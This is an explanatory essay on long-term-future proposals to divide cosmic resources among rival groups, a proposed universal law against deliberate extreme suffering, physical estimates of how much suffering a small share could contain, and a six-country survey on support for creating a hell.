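# Rules against cruelty in proposals to divide future resources among rival actors

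## Proposals to divide future resources and to forbid cruelty in every share

A division proposal is a plan to give rival groups, or rival systems of values, separate shares of the resources that humanity may one day reach in space. Each group would govern its share much as a state governs its territory. The proposals come mostly from philosophers and researchers who study the very long-term future, and they are speculative because they concern settlement that would take millions or billions of years. A group that hates some class of beings could use its share to torment them, and neighbours who had promised not to interfere would have no ground for stopping it. Some writers therefore add a minimum rule that prohibits extreme involuntary suffering in every share.

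The resources to be divided are matter and energy, chiefly stars and what orbits them. The expansion of space puts about 95% of the galaxies now visible permanently out of reach. Roughly 20 billion galaxies remain reachable in principle, and they contain at least 10²¹ stars. An equal split among ten billion people would give each person two galaxies, or about 100 billion stars.

### Reasons for dividing

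The simplest reason to divide future resources is fairness. Nobody alive has a better claim than anyone else to a galaxy that no one has visited, so equal shares are a natural starting point for people who agree on little else. Another reason is peace, because a contest for the whole gives every side a motive to strike early, and a side that is sure of a generous share has less to gain by fighting.

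People also disagree about what the resources are for. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives several reasons to expect this disagreement to grow. People today agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these help with almost any aim. A civilisation with far greater powers would run out of such all-purpose improvements and start designing lives in detail, and theories of the good life disagree about what those lives should be like. A life designed for maximum pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which is a poor result for someone who thinks that a good life consists in satisfying preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. People who start together and walk in different directions are still close after ten metres but far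 apart after a hundred miles.

They also point out that much present agreement comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after long pressure from the US federal government, the Mormon church's president reported a revelation and the church gave up polygamy. A group with its own galaxies would feel little such pressure, so dividing resources because values differ would probably let those values drift further apart.

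Disagreement also creates room for trade, because parties that want different things can each give up what they hardly value and get nearly everything they care about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trade or compromise among people who only partly agree is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential value, though only under the right conditions. Arguments of this kind have raised MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from under 1% of its potential to 5–10%.

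### Suffering risks and fanatical actors

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Researchers sort these risks by how the suffering arises. Deliberate suffering is inflicted on purpose, as in torture. Incidental suffering is a by-product of another goal, such as the suffering of animals on factory farms that exist to produce cheap meat. Natural suffering comes from natural processes, such as disease and predation among wild animals.

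Accident and nature cause most suffering today. People who worry chiefly about deliberate cruelty argue that this will change, because technology removes natural harms (deaths from infection and starvation have fallen enormously since 1800) and leaves outcomes dependent on what powerful actors want. This argument is good for disease but much weaker for suffering that is a by-product of other goals. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and Forethought puts its toll in 2025 at over 70 billion land animals, so at least one very large source of incidental suffering has grown along with human capability.

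Fanatical actors, who combine dogmatic certainty, hatred of an out-group and readiness to use any means, cause the most concern in this setting. All three elements matter. A hypothetical Nazi who considered his racial theory only probable could still change his mind. Without hatred there is no motive for mass harm, and hatred that stops short of violence does far less damage. Strong moral conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence.

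Critics reply that the main danger is an imbalance of power, not fanaticism. They argue that such an imbalance made the enormous killing of the Mongol conquests possible, and that ideology played at most a minor part. This explanation of past massacres has some merit, but it matters less for the division of space. A conqueror who wants land and tribute has no reason to keep tormenting people once he has both, and other parties can offer him a deal. A fanatic may want the torment for its own sake and see any deal as a betrayal of his beliefs.

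That undermines the case for trade, since no shared arrangement could have satisfied both Nazis and Jews. Separation would give the fanatics their own region, far from everyone they hate, but they would still have victims. Their government could punish its own dissenters, widen its definition of the enemy as purges tend to do, or create new minds in order to punish them. Outsiders might be unable to intervene. Several writers expect space to bring defence dominance, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to conquer, and this would protect a cruel regime as well as a peaceful one.

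### Three division proposals

Wiblin and Harris's interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018) contains an early, cautious form of the idea. MacAskill mainly suggested a "long reflection", in which humanity would first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, then delay settling the stars while perhaps ten billion people spent 10,000 years working out what is of value. He offered division as a fallback, since some questions might remain unsettled after the reflection. Part of civilisation could then go to common-sense values such as art and flourishing, and large parts of the rest to other values such as pure bliss.

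In the same year MacAskill suggested a cruder scheme, which would divide the universe into "ten billionths", one for each person alive, and let people trade from there. He guessed offhand that each person would get a thousand galaxies. That is about 500 times too high if only 20 billion are reachable, but the scheme doesn't depend on the number. Each person would decide how to use their own share, so if one person in a hundred were a fanatic, fanatics would start out with some 200 million galaxies. MacAskill expected "a pretty good outcome" from the scheme, but he seems to have grown more pessimistic about such plans since.

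By 2025 the emphasis had moved from dividing resources equally to giving each group the resources that best suit its preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, so adding happy lives improves the world. The majority turns the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards, and the utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy. Each side gets a future close to the best it can imagine, and the bargain might be possible even if one group were a small minority.

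In that example, the party that cares about scale ends up with nearly everything because the other party does not mind. The party that cares about scale could be utilitarian, but it could also be a fanatic who wants as many enemies as possible to suffer for as long as possible. A market that allocates distant galaxies to whoever wants them most would not distinguish between them.

The third proposal, also from 2025, is called "stratified utopia". It divides the reachable universe into nested shells centred on Earth. The inner shells go to "mundane" values, such as friendship, children and weekend parties, and the outer ones go to "exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing. The scheme has ten levels. The innermost is the present world, where people still drive to work, but without atrocities such as extreme poverty and factory farming. The next levels add better institutions, lives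 that last centuries, material abundance, redesigned bodies, and minds that run on computers. The outer levels contain minds with nothing human about them, then beings in states of optimised welfare, and finally matter arranged however best serves humanity's idealised values, possibly with no one there to experience anything.

The author rests the forecast on four premises and gives each a probability:

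- resources go to the values that care about them most (75%);
- mundane and exotic values carry comparable weight when the allocation happens (50%);
- the two sets of values go on wanting different resources (45%);
- the arrangement lasts (30%).

Multiplying the four gives 0.0506, or about 5%. The author calls the multiplication naive and expects to revise the figure, so it is best taken to mean that the outcome is unlikely but worth thinking about.

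The scheme needs firewalls that stop information about outer shells from reaching inner ones, so that people near Earth can live traditional lives undisturbed. The same firewalls would keep them from learning of an atrocity further out. The author also concedes that the sorting has a harmful counterpart, with ordinary misery near Earth, simulated hells beyond it, and at the edge matter that produces suffering as efficiently as physics allows.

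All three schemes resemble older ideas about self-governing communities, such as Robert Nozick's framework for utopia and the later thought experiment called Archipelago.

### A worked division

The stratified scheme comes with a small numerical example that shows why trade looks so attractive. Let x be the fraction of near resources that goes to the exotic side and y the fraction of far resources that goes to it. The mundane side gets the rest of each. Write M for how well the mundane side does by its own standards and E for how well the exotic side does:

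M = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

E = x + 100y

Each side values one kind of resource a hundred times as much as the other. If they split everything equally, x and y are both 0.5, and each side scores 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If they specialise, the mundane side takes everything near (x = 0), the exotic side takes everything far (y = 1), and each scores 100. Owning the entire universe would give either side 101, so each gives up half of that maximum under the equal split and about 1% under specialisation.

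Specialisation is also the solution under standard bargaining theory. If the disagreement point (what each party gets if bargaining fails) is the equal split, specialisation gains each side 49.5. No other division gives a larger product of the two gains, which is what John Nash's bargaining solution maximises. Specialisation is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each side's gain is proportional to the most it could hope to gain.

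All of this assumes, as the two formulas do, that M depends only on what the mundane side holds, so nothing that happens inside the exotic share can make the mundane side better or worse off.

Suppose that the exotic side is fanatical and uses its far resources to make others suffer, and that the mundane side cares about the victims. Let k stand for how bad the mundane side would judge the suffering to be if the whole far region went to this use. For simplicity, leave out any cruelty near Earth. Then

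M = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y) − ky

and E stays as it was.

| Division | E | M if k = 0 | M if k = 50 | M if k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (x = 0.5, y = 0.5) | 50.5 | 50.5 | 25.5 | −99.5 |
| Specialisation (x = 0, y = 1) | 100 | 100 | 50 | −200 |
| Reversed specialisation (x = 1, y = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trade is still worth making at k = 50, and the break-even point is k = 99. Above that, specialisation is worse for the mundane side than the equal split, and worse even than the perverse arrangement in which that side gives up Earth and everything near it to keep the far galaxies from the fanatics.

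The new term does not depend on distance, so moving the exotic share ten billion light years further away changes neither k nor y. The move would help only if the mundane side cared less about suffering that was further away. Some people do feel that way, and separation would stop the suffering from bothering them, but it would leave the victims no better off.

Shrinking the fanatics' share reduces the harm only in proportion. If fanatics hold 1% of the far region and harmless utilitarians hold the rest, the term shrinks to 0.01ky, and the tipping point for k rises from 99 to 9,900. Whether that is reassuring depends on how large k can get, which depends partly on how much suffering a given amount of energy can sustain.

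Under a minimum rule, both sides in this example would specialise, and the exotic side would agree to inflict no suffering, which lowers its score by r. The mundane side would score 100 and the exotic side 100 − r, which is still more than its 50.5 from the equal split as long as r is below 49.5. A group for which cruelty is a minor part of its plans should accept. A group that wants its galaxies mainly to punish people has an r near 100 and will refuse. It may also find that threatening cruelty gives it leverage in a negotiation.

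### Utopias that others find abhorrent

A reader of the stratified scheme raised a version of this problem against it, arguing that some people's ideal worlds are worse than nothing to others. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering, while another thinks that life in an environment run entirely by AI would be a kind of torture for everyone in it. The critic argued that no compromise is possible between these two people, even if the universe is split up.

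The author replied that the scheme makes a claim about the values people actually hold and does not need every conceivable pair of values to be compatible. People who see nature as a horror also tend to care about scale and the far future, so distant galaxies would matter to them far more than Earth. The author admitted having no good answer for an invented value system that assigns −1 to any world with suffering on Earth and 0 to every other world, but thought it rare. Disputed holy places seemed a more common difficulty. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were demolished to make way for it. The critic answered that the main question is how rare such conflicts are, and that both kinds of people in the original example exist, so somebody loses.

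The critic's argument is stronger than the reply. The reply addresses disputes over who gets Earth but not disputes over what happens elsewhere, which the trait it relies on makes worse. Someone who cares about suffering at every distance and in proportion to its amount will trade Earth for a larger share of the far galaxies, but will also have the largest k for whatever happens in the galaxies that go to others.

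### Separate shares or pooled votes

An alternative to dividing resources is pooled voting, in which every actor has a vote on what happens everywhere instead of controlling a separate share.

The researchers most concerned about fanaticism think that both arrangements are vulnerable. Broad sovereignty, the recognised right to govern a territory without outside interference, leaves a fanatical group unchecked inside its borders. Pooled voting seems safer because fanatics will probably be a minority and the majority would block the worst outcomes, but a minority can trade its votes for concessions, such as a harsher penal code or a territory of its own. If two large blocs hold 47 and 45 of 100 seats, a fanatical party with the other 8 can decide any vote on which the blocs oppose each other. Holding seats may also make the party's doctrines seem more respectable. Supermajority rules make such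 a party less often decisive when others want to pass something, but they also make it easier for a minority to veto outcomes that nearly everyone else would welcome.

Humanity also cannot leave the matter to a long reflection, because one of the questions is whether fanatics may join it, and someone has to decide that first. More realistic systems would make many small decisions over time and include diverse voices while limiting the outcomes they may choose. Those systems would still need a line between what is tolerable and what is not.

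### The proposed universal law

The same researchers set that limit in a founding charter, a sort of intergalactic constitution for the period after machines surpass human intelligence. They suggest that its most important provision would plausibly be universal laws "prohibiting deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering upon any sentient being". This is the most developed version of the minimum rule, and nearly every word in it affects what it prohibits.

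"Universal" means that no share can opt out, so the law limits sovereignty. "Deliberately" confines the law to suffering that someone aims to cause, which excludes incidental and natural suffering, two of the three kinds of s-risk. A share whose economy ran on miserable digital workers would arguably comply if its rulers wanted the work and were indifferent to the misery. "Inflicting" refers to acts, so it is unclear whether a government breaks the law by failing to stop a private citizen from running a torture chamber.

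"Extreme" sets a threshold high enough to allow prisons, harsh climates and strict upbringings, but the proposal does not say where the threshold lies. "Involuntary" exempts ascetics who fast and athletes who train through pain. It also creates a loophole, because a sufficiently advanced power could manufacture consent. Forethought raises the possibility of digital minds designed never to complain and even to enjoy their servitude. Minds that enjoy their servitude are at least not suffering from it, so a harder case for the law is a mind that suffers terribly but agrees to it because someone built it or brought it up to agree.

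"Any sentient being" covers every being, biological or digital, that can have good or bad experiences. The law therefore extends beyond human rights to animals and simulated minds, and applying it requires a way to tell which systems are sentient.

The drafters would also extend the principle to protect fanatics. If fanatics may not create what everyone else regards as extreme disvalue, then others should not gratuitously create what fanatics regard as extreme disvalue, for instance by burning their holy books, unless there are very strong reasons. This makes sense as a gesture of fairness and might make the charter easier to sign, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a minimum. Fanatics take extreme offence at many things, including music, divorce and other people's religions, and a rule that gave weight to all of them would leave people very little they could do with their shares.

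The drafters leave to future work the exact provisions and the question of who judges what is intolerable. They expect whoever first builds a superintelligence that follows its makers' wishes to have extraordinary bargaining power over the text, with others influencing it less directly. Existing bodies such as the UN Human Rights Council and the International Criminal Court might supply a foundation, although their enforcement is very imperfect even on one planet. The drafters do not say how anyone would monitor or enforce such a law across intergalactic space.

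## Physical estimates of the suffering a small share could contain

The researchers most concerned about fanaticism claim that fanatics who held only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering. Whether this is true depends on how much energy that share would contain, how many minds the energy could sustain, and how much of the energy a cruel regime would devote to cruelty. Astronomers can estimate the energy fairly well, but estimates of the number of minds are much rougher, and any figure for the amount devoted to cruelty is a guess about psychology.

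### What one actor could reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) derived the figure of 20 billion reachable galaxies from the distance that light can still cover. A signal that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Ord multiplied the volume of a sphere with that radius by the average density of galaxies, got about 17.5 billion, and rounded up because the density is uncertain. The calculation assumes that dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of space, stays constant over time. Some evidence casts doubt on that assumption, and the limits would change if dark energy varied.

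Spacecraft are slower than light, so 20 billion is an upper limit. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how far probes would get if they coasted after a single launch. The last column below divides their totals, and Ord's, among ten billion people.

| Launch speed | Reachable galaxies | Galaxies per person |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 20 billion | 2 |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | 0.41 |
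| 80% of light speed | 762 million | 0.08 |
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 0.01 |

An equal share comes to less than one galaxy at any speed a probe could reach. MacAskill's guess of a thousand galaxies each is far too high even for probes travelling at the speed of light, and about 86,000 times too high at half that speed.

The figures fall so steeply partly because the expansion of the universe reduces a coasting probe's momentum. A probe that kept re-accelerating to half the speed of light would cover half the distance that light covers, so it could reach an eighth of the volume. That volume contains 2.5 billion galaxies, about twenty times the number in the bottom row. Coasting roughly halves the distance again, which reduces the volume by another factor of eight. Most of the remaining gap arises because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

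Galaxies are a poor unit of measure because most are much smaller than the Milky Way. Ord puts the light output of all reachable stars at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts and that of the Milky Way at 4 × 10³⁷. A ten-billionth of the total is 4 × 10³⁶ watts, which is the output of two average galaxies but only a tenth of the Milky Way's. If MacAskill was picturing galaxies like ours, he was off by a factor of 10,000.

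Still, a tenth of the Milky Way's light output equals that of ten billion Suns. The settlers' departure date also matters little. The expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies a year out of reach, so waiting 10,000 years for a long reflection would lose roughly two millionths of the total.

### What a billionth of a star could sustain

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A billionth of that is 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts, about twice the sunlight that falls on Earth and some 30,000 times the power that humanity controls today. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a billionth of the Sun's output matches the power use of about 19 quadrillion brains. Roughly 120 billion humans have ever been born, so this is about 160,000 brains for each of them.

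A civilisation able to settle other galaxies could easily power and store these 19 quadrillion minds. If solar collectors were one-third efficient, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, powering the minds would take about 126 million square kilometres of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a little less than Earth's land area. They calculate that automated machinery could take Mercury apart and surround the whole Sun with collectors in just over 31 years. They also estimate that the connections in one brain would take about 100 terabytes to store. At the density of DNA, the data for all the minds would weigh around 17,000 tonnes.

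In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a similar estimate of 10²⁵ minds for a single star, which Sotala and Gloor (2017) cite in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. Dividing the Sun's output among that many minds gives 38 watts per mind, which differs from the brain calculation by a factor of about two.

These numbers hold only if a digital mind runs on no more power than a brain, with nothing set aside for its surroundings, cooling or supervision. It would also have to think at about human speed. Above all, it would have to be able to suffer, and as badly as a person can.

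The assumption about power is the least worrying. If each mind needed a megawatt, 50,000 times what a brain uses, a billionth of the Sun's output could still run 380 billion of them, three times the number of people ever born. The assumption that digital minds can suffer matters more, because if they feel nothing, their total suffering is zero however many there are. No accepted test can show whether they feel anything, and the estimate depends heavily on the answer. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that falls on Earth, enough to support about 15 billion biological people at Earth's present ratio of people to sunlight. Digital minds that each used as much power as a brain would raise that count by a factor of about a million.

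### The 1% claim

Total suffering in a share is the product of four quantities:

T = s × R × f × u

Here s is the share, R is all reachable resources, f is the fraction of the share its holder devotes to cruelty, and u is the suffering each unit of resources produces. In the stratified example, k is R × f × u as the mundane side judges it.

Sotala and Gloor define "astronomical" suffering as severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Even if every human ever born had lived to 80 and suffered at every moment, 19 quadrillion tormented minds would match humanity's total in under five hours.

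The definition also covers animals, though, and nobody knows how much they have suffered over half a billion years. If they suffered a billion times that exaggerated human total, the minds that one Sun-like star could power would match it in under five hours. If they suffered a million billion times the human total, those minds would need about 500 years, which is still very short compared with a star's lifetime.

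One per cent of the reachable universe gives off 4 × 10⁴⁴ watts, the light of about 10¹⁸ Suns. A fanatical regime with that share could power the 19 quadrillion minds using a fraction f of only about 10⁻²⁷ of its output. The claim therefore holds by an enormous margin, provided that digital minds can suffer. A single fanatic with a ten-billionth share could also power that many minds. If probes travelled at half the speed of light, the reachable universe would shrink by a factor of about 170, but the margin would still exceed twenty orders of magnitude.

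Some writers on s-risks use a relative standard, under which suffering is cosmically significant if it is large compared with what the future would contain anyway. Whether the suffering in a 1% share meets that standard depends on how much there is elsewhere. Suppose every region holds minds at the same density, the fanatics who control the 1% torment a tenth of theirs, and elsewhere one mind in a thousand suffers as badly by accident. The two totals would be about equal. If a smaller fraction suffered elsewhere, the fanatics would cause most of the suffering in existence.

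Small fanatical states today are a poor guide to how much suffering a small share of future resources could contain. People elsewhere can take some comfort from North Korea having about 0.3% of the world's population, but that comfort depends on limits that would not hold in space. A state on Earth can hurt only people who already exist and whom it can reach. It has to feed its prisoners and pay their guards, its victims eventually die, and it needs most of its subjects fit for work.

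A regime with its own galaxies could create victims at will. If machines can do any task that people can, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the regime would need no human guards or workers, and digital prisoners would never have to die. It would also control around 3 × 10³¹ times as much power as humanity does now, and Ord notes that the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years.

### Weight in the whole

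An amount of suffering can be astronomical and still be small beside everything else. Suppose that the holder of share s uses all of it cruelly and that everyone else uses their resources well. If each unit used well produces g of value and each unit used cruelly produces b of disvalue, the total is

(1 − s)g − sb

and it comes to zero when

b/g = (1 − s)/s

For a 1% share the right-hand side is 99, so the bad cancels the good only if a unit of cruelty is 99 times as intense as a unit of flourishing. For a 10% share the figure is 9, and for a ten-billionth share it is about ten billion. (The 99 here is different from the 99 in the stratified example, which was the point at which specialisation stopped being worthwhile.)

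If the regime uses only a fraction f of its share for cruelty and wastes the rest, the figure rises to (1 − s)/(sf). When s is 1% and f is 10%, that is 990. If the fanatics torment 19 quadrillion minds and nobody else, it is about 10²⁹, so a crime far larger than all those in human history combined would make almost no difference to the sum.

Sotala and Gloor distinguish an "astronomical suffering outcome", in which a fraction of the population suffers more than all of Earth's history contains, from a "net suffering outcome", in which more people have lives filled mostly with suffering than lives filled mostly with happiness. A cruel 1% share would normally produce the first without the second.

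But the ratio of 99 is per unit of resources, and the two sides may not support the same number of minds per watt. Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, or 1,500 for each living person. Suppose the contented majority lived at that standard while the fanatics ran their victims on 20 watts each. The fanatics could run 75 minds on the power used by one contented person, and each victim would have to suffer only 1.3 times as intensely as a contented person is happy for the suffering to cancel out the happiness. If the fanatics' share were slightly above 1.3%, their victims would outnumber everybody else.

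The majority could run its own citizens on equally few resources, which would bring the figure back to 99, but people who want gardens and weekend parties may not wish to. Forethought allows for this kind of asymmetry, noting that some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than any goods that would compensate for them.

How to weigh suffering against happiness also depends on one's ethics, and there is no natural unit for comparing them. A classical utilitarian who weighs the two symmetrically would find that using 1% of resources for cruelty leaves 98% of the best possible total. Sotala and Gloor expect such a person to want to avoid astronomical suffering, but perhaps to accept it if a larger amount of happiness could not be achieved without it.

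On other views, the acceptable cruel share is much smaller. Prioritarians give extra weight to whoever is worst off, which raises b. People who think making existing people happy matters more than adding new happy people will put g close to zero for most of these galaxies, since nobody lives there yet. For anyone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture, b/g is infinite and no cruel share is small enough to accept.

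### Views on which value has limits

The break-even formula assumes that value grows in proportion to resources. On some views value is bounded, so beyond a certain point another galaxy of good lives adds almost nothing. How goods and bads combine then matters a great deal. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the ceiling to the result. Separate aggregation applies a ceiling to the goods, and a floor to the bads if there is one, before adding the two.

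Forethought works through these cases for threats that are carried out, but the arithmetic is the same when a regime is cruel for its own sake. Suppose the universe contains 100 million units of resources, fanatics turn 1 million of them into suffering, and everyone else turns the other 99 million into good lives. In the cases where value has a ceiling, suppose the ceiling is 100.

| View | Sum | Result | Best possible |
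|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, equal weights | 99 million − 1 million | 98 million | 100 million |
| No limits, bads count 1,000 times as much | 99 million − 1,000 million | −901 million | 100 million |
| Ceiling, joint, equal weights | 98 million, cut to 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ceiling, joint, bads count 1,000 times as much | 99 million − 1,000 million | −901 million, or the floor if there is one | 100 |
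| Ceiling and equal floor, separate | 100 − 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ceiling but no floor, separate | 100 − 1 million | −999,900 | 100 |

Under joint aggregation with equal weights, the cruel share does not reduce the total value. Under separate aggregation, it cancels or far outweighs the value of everything else, even though suffering has no extra weight. Shrinking the share hardly helps in the separate case. If the fanatics held 0.01% of resources instead of 1%, they would still produce 10,000 units of suffering, a hundred times the amount needed to reach the floor. The total would rise above zero only if their cruelty used less than a millionth of all resources.

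Both ways of adding up value have troubling implications. Joint aggregation implies that once the rest of the universe is good enough, adding a galaxy of torment makes no difference to total value, which is hard to believe. Separate aggregation implies that once the value of goods reaches its ceiling, no further happiness can offset even a mild pain. If the disvalue of suffering is also limited by a floor, separate aggregation implies that further torment makes no difference once that floor is reached.

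MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend being very uncertain about which view is correct. Since most of the views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, they conclude that preventing such threats deserves serious effort, even if it requires some sacrifice. The table supports the same conclusion about cruel shares, because the future is close to its best only in the first and third rows.

### Reasons the estimate may be too high

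Most people who want others to suffer, however many there are, may want only a limited amount of suffering. For example, a tyrant who wants a hundred enemies to suffer for a century would cause 10,000 years of suffering, which is appalling but nowhere near astronomical.

The limit has to apply to the duration of suffering as well as the number of victims. If a fanatic wanted exactly one victim for every human ever born, the victims would need 2.4 trillion watts at 20 watts each, a fifth of the power humanity controls today. Over a million years, their suffering would exceed the exaggerated human total by a factor of more than 10,000. Belief in eternal punishment is common enough that this kind of desire can't be dismissed.

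Cruelty would also compete with other uses of the same resources. Forethought argues that very rich actors will spend most of their resources on whichever desires are slowest to satiate, which need not be cruel. Someone might want ever more shrines to himself, galaxies to own as collector's items, or larger works of art than a rival has.

Billionaires' donations give a rough idea of how little of a fortune may go to ideals. They total about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what billionaires' wealth would earn at a 5% return. If a fanatical regime used the same fraction (f) of a 1% share for cruelty, the break-even intensity would rise from 99 to 1,650. That matters when weighing the good against the bad, but the suffering would still be astronomical unless f fell below about 10⁻²⁷.

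Accounting for energy is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it. Starlight carries away less than 0.1% of the mass of stars, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. Ord adds that computing takes less energy as the universe cools, so a regime that waited 500 billion years might in theory get a trillion times as much computation from the same energy. He treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may not work reliably at such low temperatures.

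The strongest reason for caution about these estimates is doubt about whether digital minds can suffer. A sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that they can could divide the expected suffering by a hundred and still get an astronomical figure. But that figure is an average, and the sceptic still thinks the most likely amount of suffering is zero.

Even then, the 1% claim would not fail, because a regime could also hold biological victims. The starlight in a 1% share equals the sunlight falling on about 2 × 10²⁷ Earths. If only a trillionth of it fell on planets like Earth with populations as large as ours, they would have about 10²⁵ inhabitants. But Ord thinks travel between galaxies would be particularly hard for biological humans, so a regime without digital minds would have to find a way to transport people for millions of years or grow them on arrival.

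## Survey evidence on who wants others to suffer, and the claim that some deserve it

How much suffering there would be in a share ruled by fanatics depends on what they want. To gauge how common the wish for others to suffer is, the researchers who proposed the universal law asked people in six countries whether anyone should be in extreme pain forever. A worrying minority said yes. Many of them presumably think the victims would deserve it, so they would see a minimum rule as an obstacle to justice.

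### The survey

The researchers questioned 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the responses of 1,084 for analysis. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if there were no hell, people should create one to punish the evil with extreme suffering forever. The second was that the world should have a system that causes deserving people unbearable, endless pain. The third was that the participant would personally create such a system if able to.

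The researchers counted participants as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with a statement, chose "forever" (the last of eleven options) for how long the most evil people should be in unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves such pain forever.

| Statement | Strict measure: US, UK, Pakistan | Strict measure: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Simple agreement: US, UK | Simple agreement: the other four countries |
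|---|---|---|---|---|
| People should create a hell | 11–14% | 19–25% | 18–20% | 51–57% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% | 13–18% | 39–53% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% | 15% | 35–52% |

More than half of the participants said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%.

People who wanted to create a hell tended to score higher on a sadism scale (a rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match). The researchers chose a scale with no items about people deserving to suffer, so shared wording does not explain the correlation. Correlations with several items on fanaticism ran from 0.26 to 0.37, and the highest was for the view that society should always uphold the participant's core beliefs, whether or not others agree. These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that sadism accounts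 for about 6% of the variation in how people ranked on the hell question, and no single fanaticism item accounts for more than 14%.

In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the strict measure gives 16–25% across the three statements, above the researchers' rough estimate that 6–12% of the world's population are fanatics. Unless fanatics are unusually common in those countries, many people there who endorsed eternal torment either are not fanatics or did not mean what they said.

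### How far to trust the answers

The researchers excluded nearly two thirds of the participants from the analysis. They dropped people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an implausible age. They also dropped anyone whose answers for the proportion of humanity that deserves an extremely happy life and the proportion that deserves unbearable pain forever added up to more than 110%. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample remained. If each country supplied a sixth of the original participants, that was about 67 people, seven of whom (10.5%) met the strict measure for creating a hell.

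Random clicking cannot explain the results. Someone who answered at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven, choose "forever" one time in eleven, and almost always pick 1% or more. About 4% of random clickers would therefore meet the strict measure, and all the reported figures are higher.

It is harder to rule out that some participants tended to agree with whatever statement they were shown. One of the researchers reported that the proportion of consistent and concerning answers stayed about the same when they removed all the attention checks. This is a little odd, because if 12% of the third who passed the checks met the measure and everyone else clicked at random, the figure for the whole sample would fall to about 7%. The excluded participants were therefore probably not clicking at random, and whatever led them to endorse eternal pain may also have influenced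 some of those who stayed in. The exclusions greatly changed the results on other questions. Before them, a quarter of Chinese participants said that at least 58% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. Afterwards, a quarter said at least 10%.

The samples do not represent their countries. Of the Americans recruited through one platform, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on another platform, which is much closer to the national figure. Professionals translated the questions, but "evil" or "deserve" may still be a stronger or weaker word in another language. Participants paid per survey also have a reason to hurry, and the researchers suspect that some of them treated a question about eternal torment as a chance to express disapproval of evil people.

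Earlier psychology research suggests that ordinary attitudes are milder. Work by Kevin Carlsmith (2006) and by Goodwin and Gromet (2014) supports the view that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive. But most people seem to want punishment for a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers, and they don't endorse permanent agony. This is hard to reconcile with a survey in which the typical participant condemned tens of millions of people to it. The most likely explanation is that many participants gave little thought to what the percentages meant.

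The researchers have a fair reply to the complaint that their questions were hypothetical. With a sufficiently powerful AI, carrying out a wish might take no more effort than answering a survey, and people find it easier to do harm from a distance. The crew of the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima probably could not have killed the city's inhabitants by hand. But someone about to create a hell would have more time to reconsider than someone hurrying through a questionnaire. Long interviews that tested whether people held to their answers would be more informative than another such survey.

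The survey is good evidence that some people in all six countries want others to suffer, but poor evidence for exact percentages or for ranking the countries. A small percentage would matter most if each person received a share to govern alone. If groups received the shares, a minority scattered through every group would have to take over a group before it could act on that wish.

### Fanaticism in past mass killings

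Fanatics have taken over large states before. The same researchers listed the deadliest mass killings since 1800 and judged that fanaticism was a major driver in eight of the worst ten. They attributed the other two, King Leopold's rule in the Congo and the First World War, mainly to greed and to competition between great powers, respectively. These ten events account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in all 116 events that killed more than 100,000 people.

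The list depends on several choices. It covers only the intentional killing of people, so it leaves out pandemics, accidental famines and the killing of animals. It starts in 1800, which excludes most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed over 15 million people. It also splits the Second World War into three entries. Merging them would leave six fanatical cases out of eight and make room for two more events, so that choice alone could not overturn the result. The researchers, who say they are not historians, themselves decided which cases counted as fanatical.

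One critic suspected circular reasoning, since a list of intentional killings might be bound to include fanatics. The researchers rightly answered that people also kill on purpose for land, resources or personal glory, and that two such cases made the list. They left out accidental deaths because they expect technology to prevent more and more of them.

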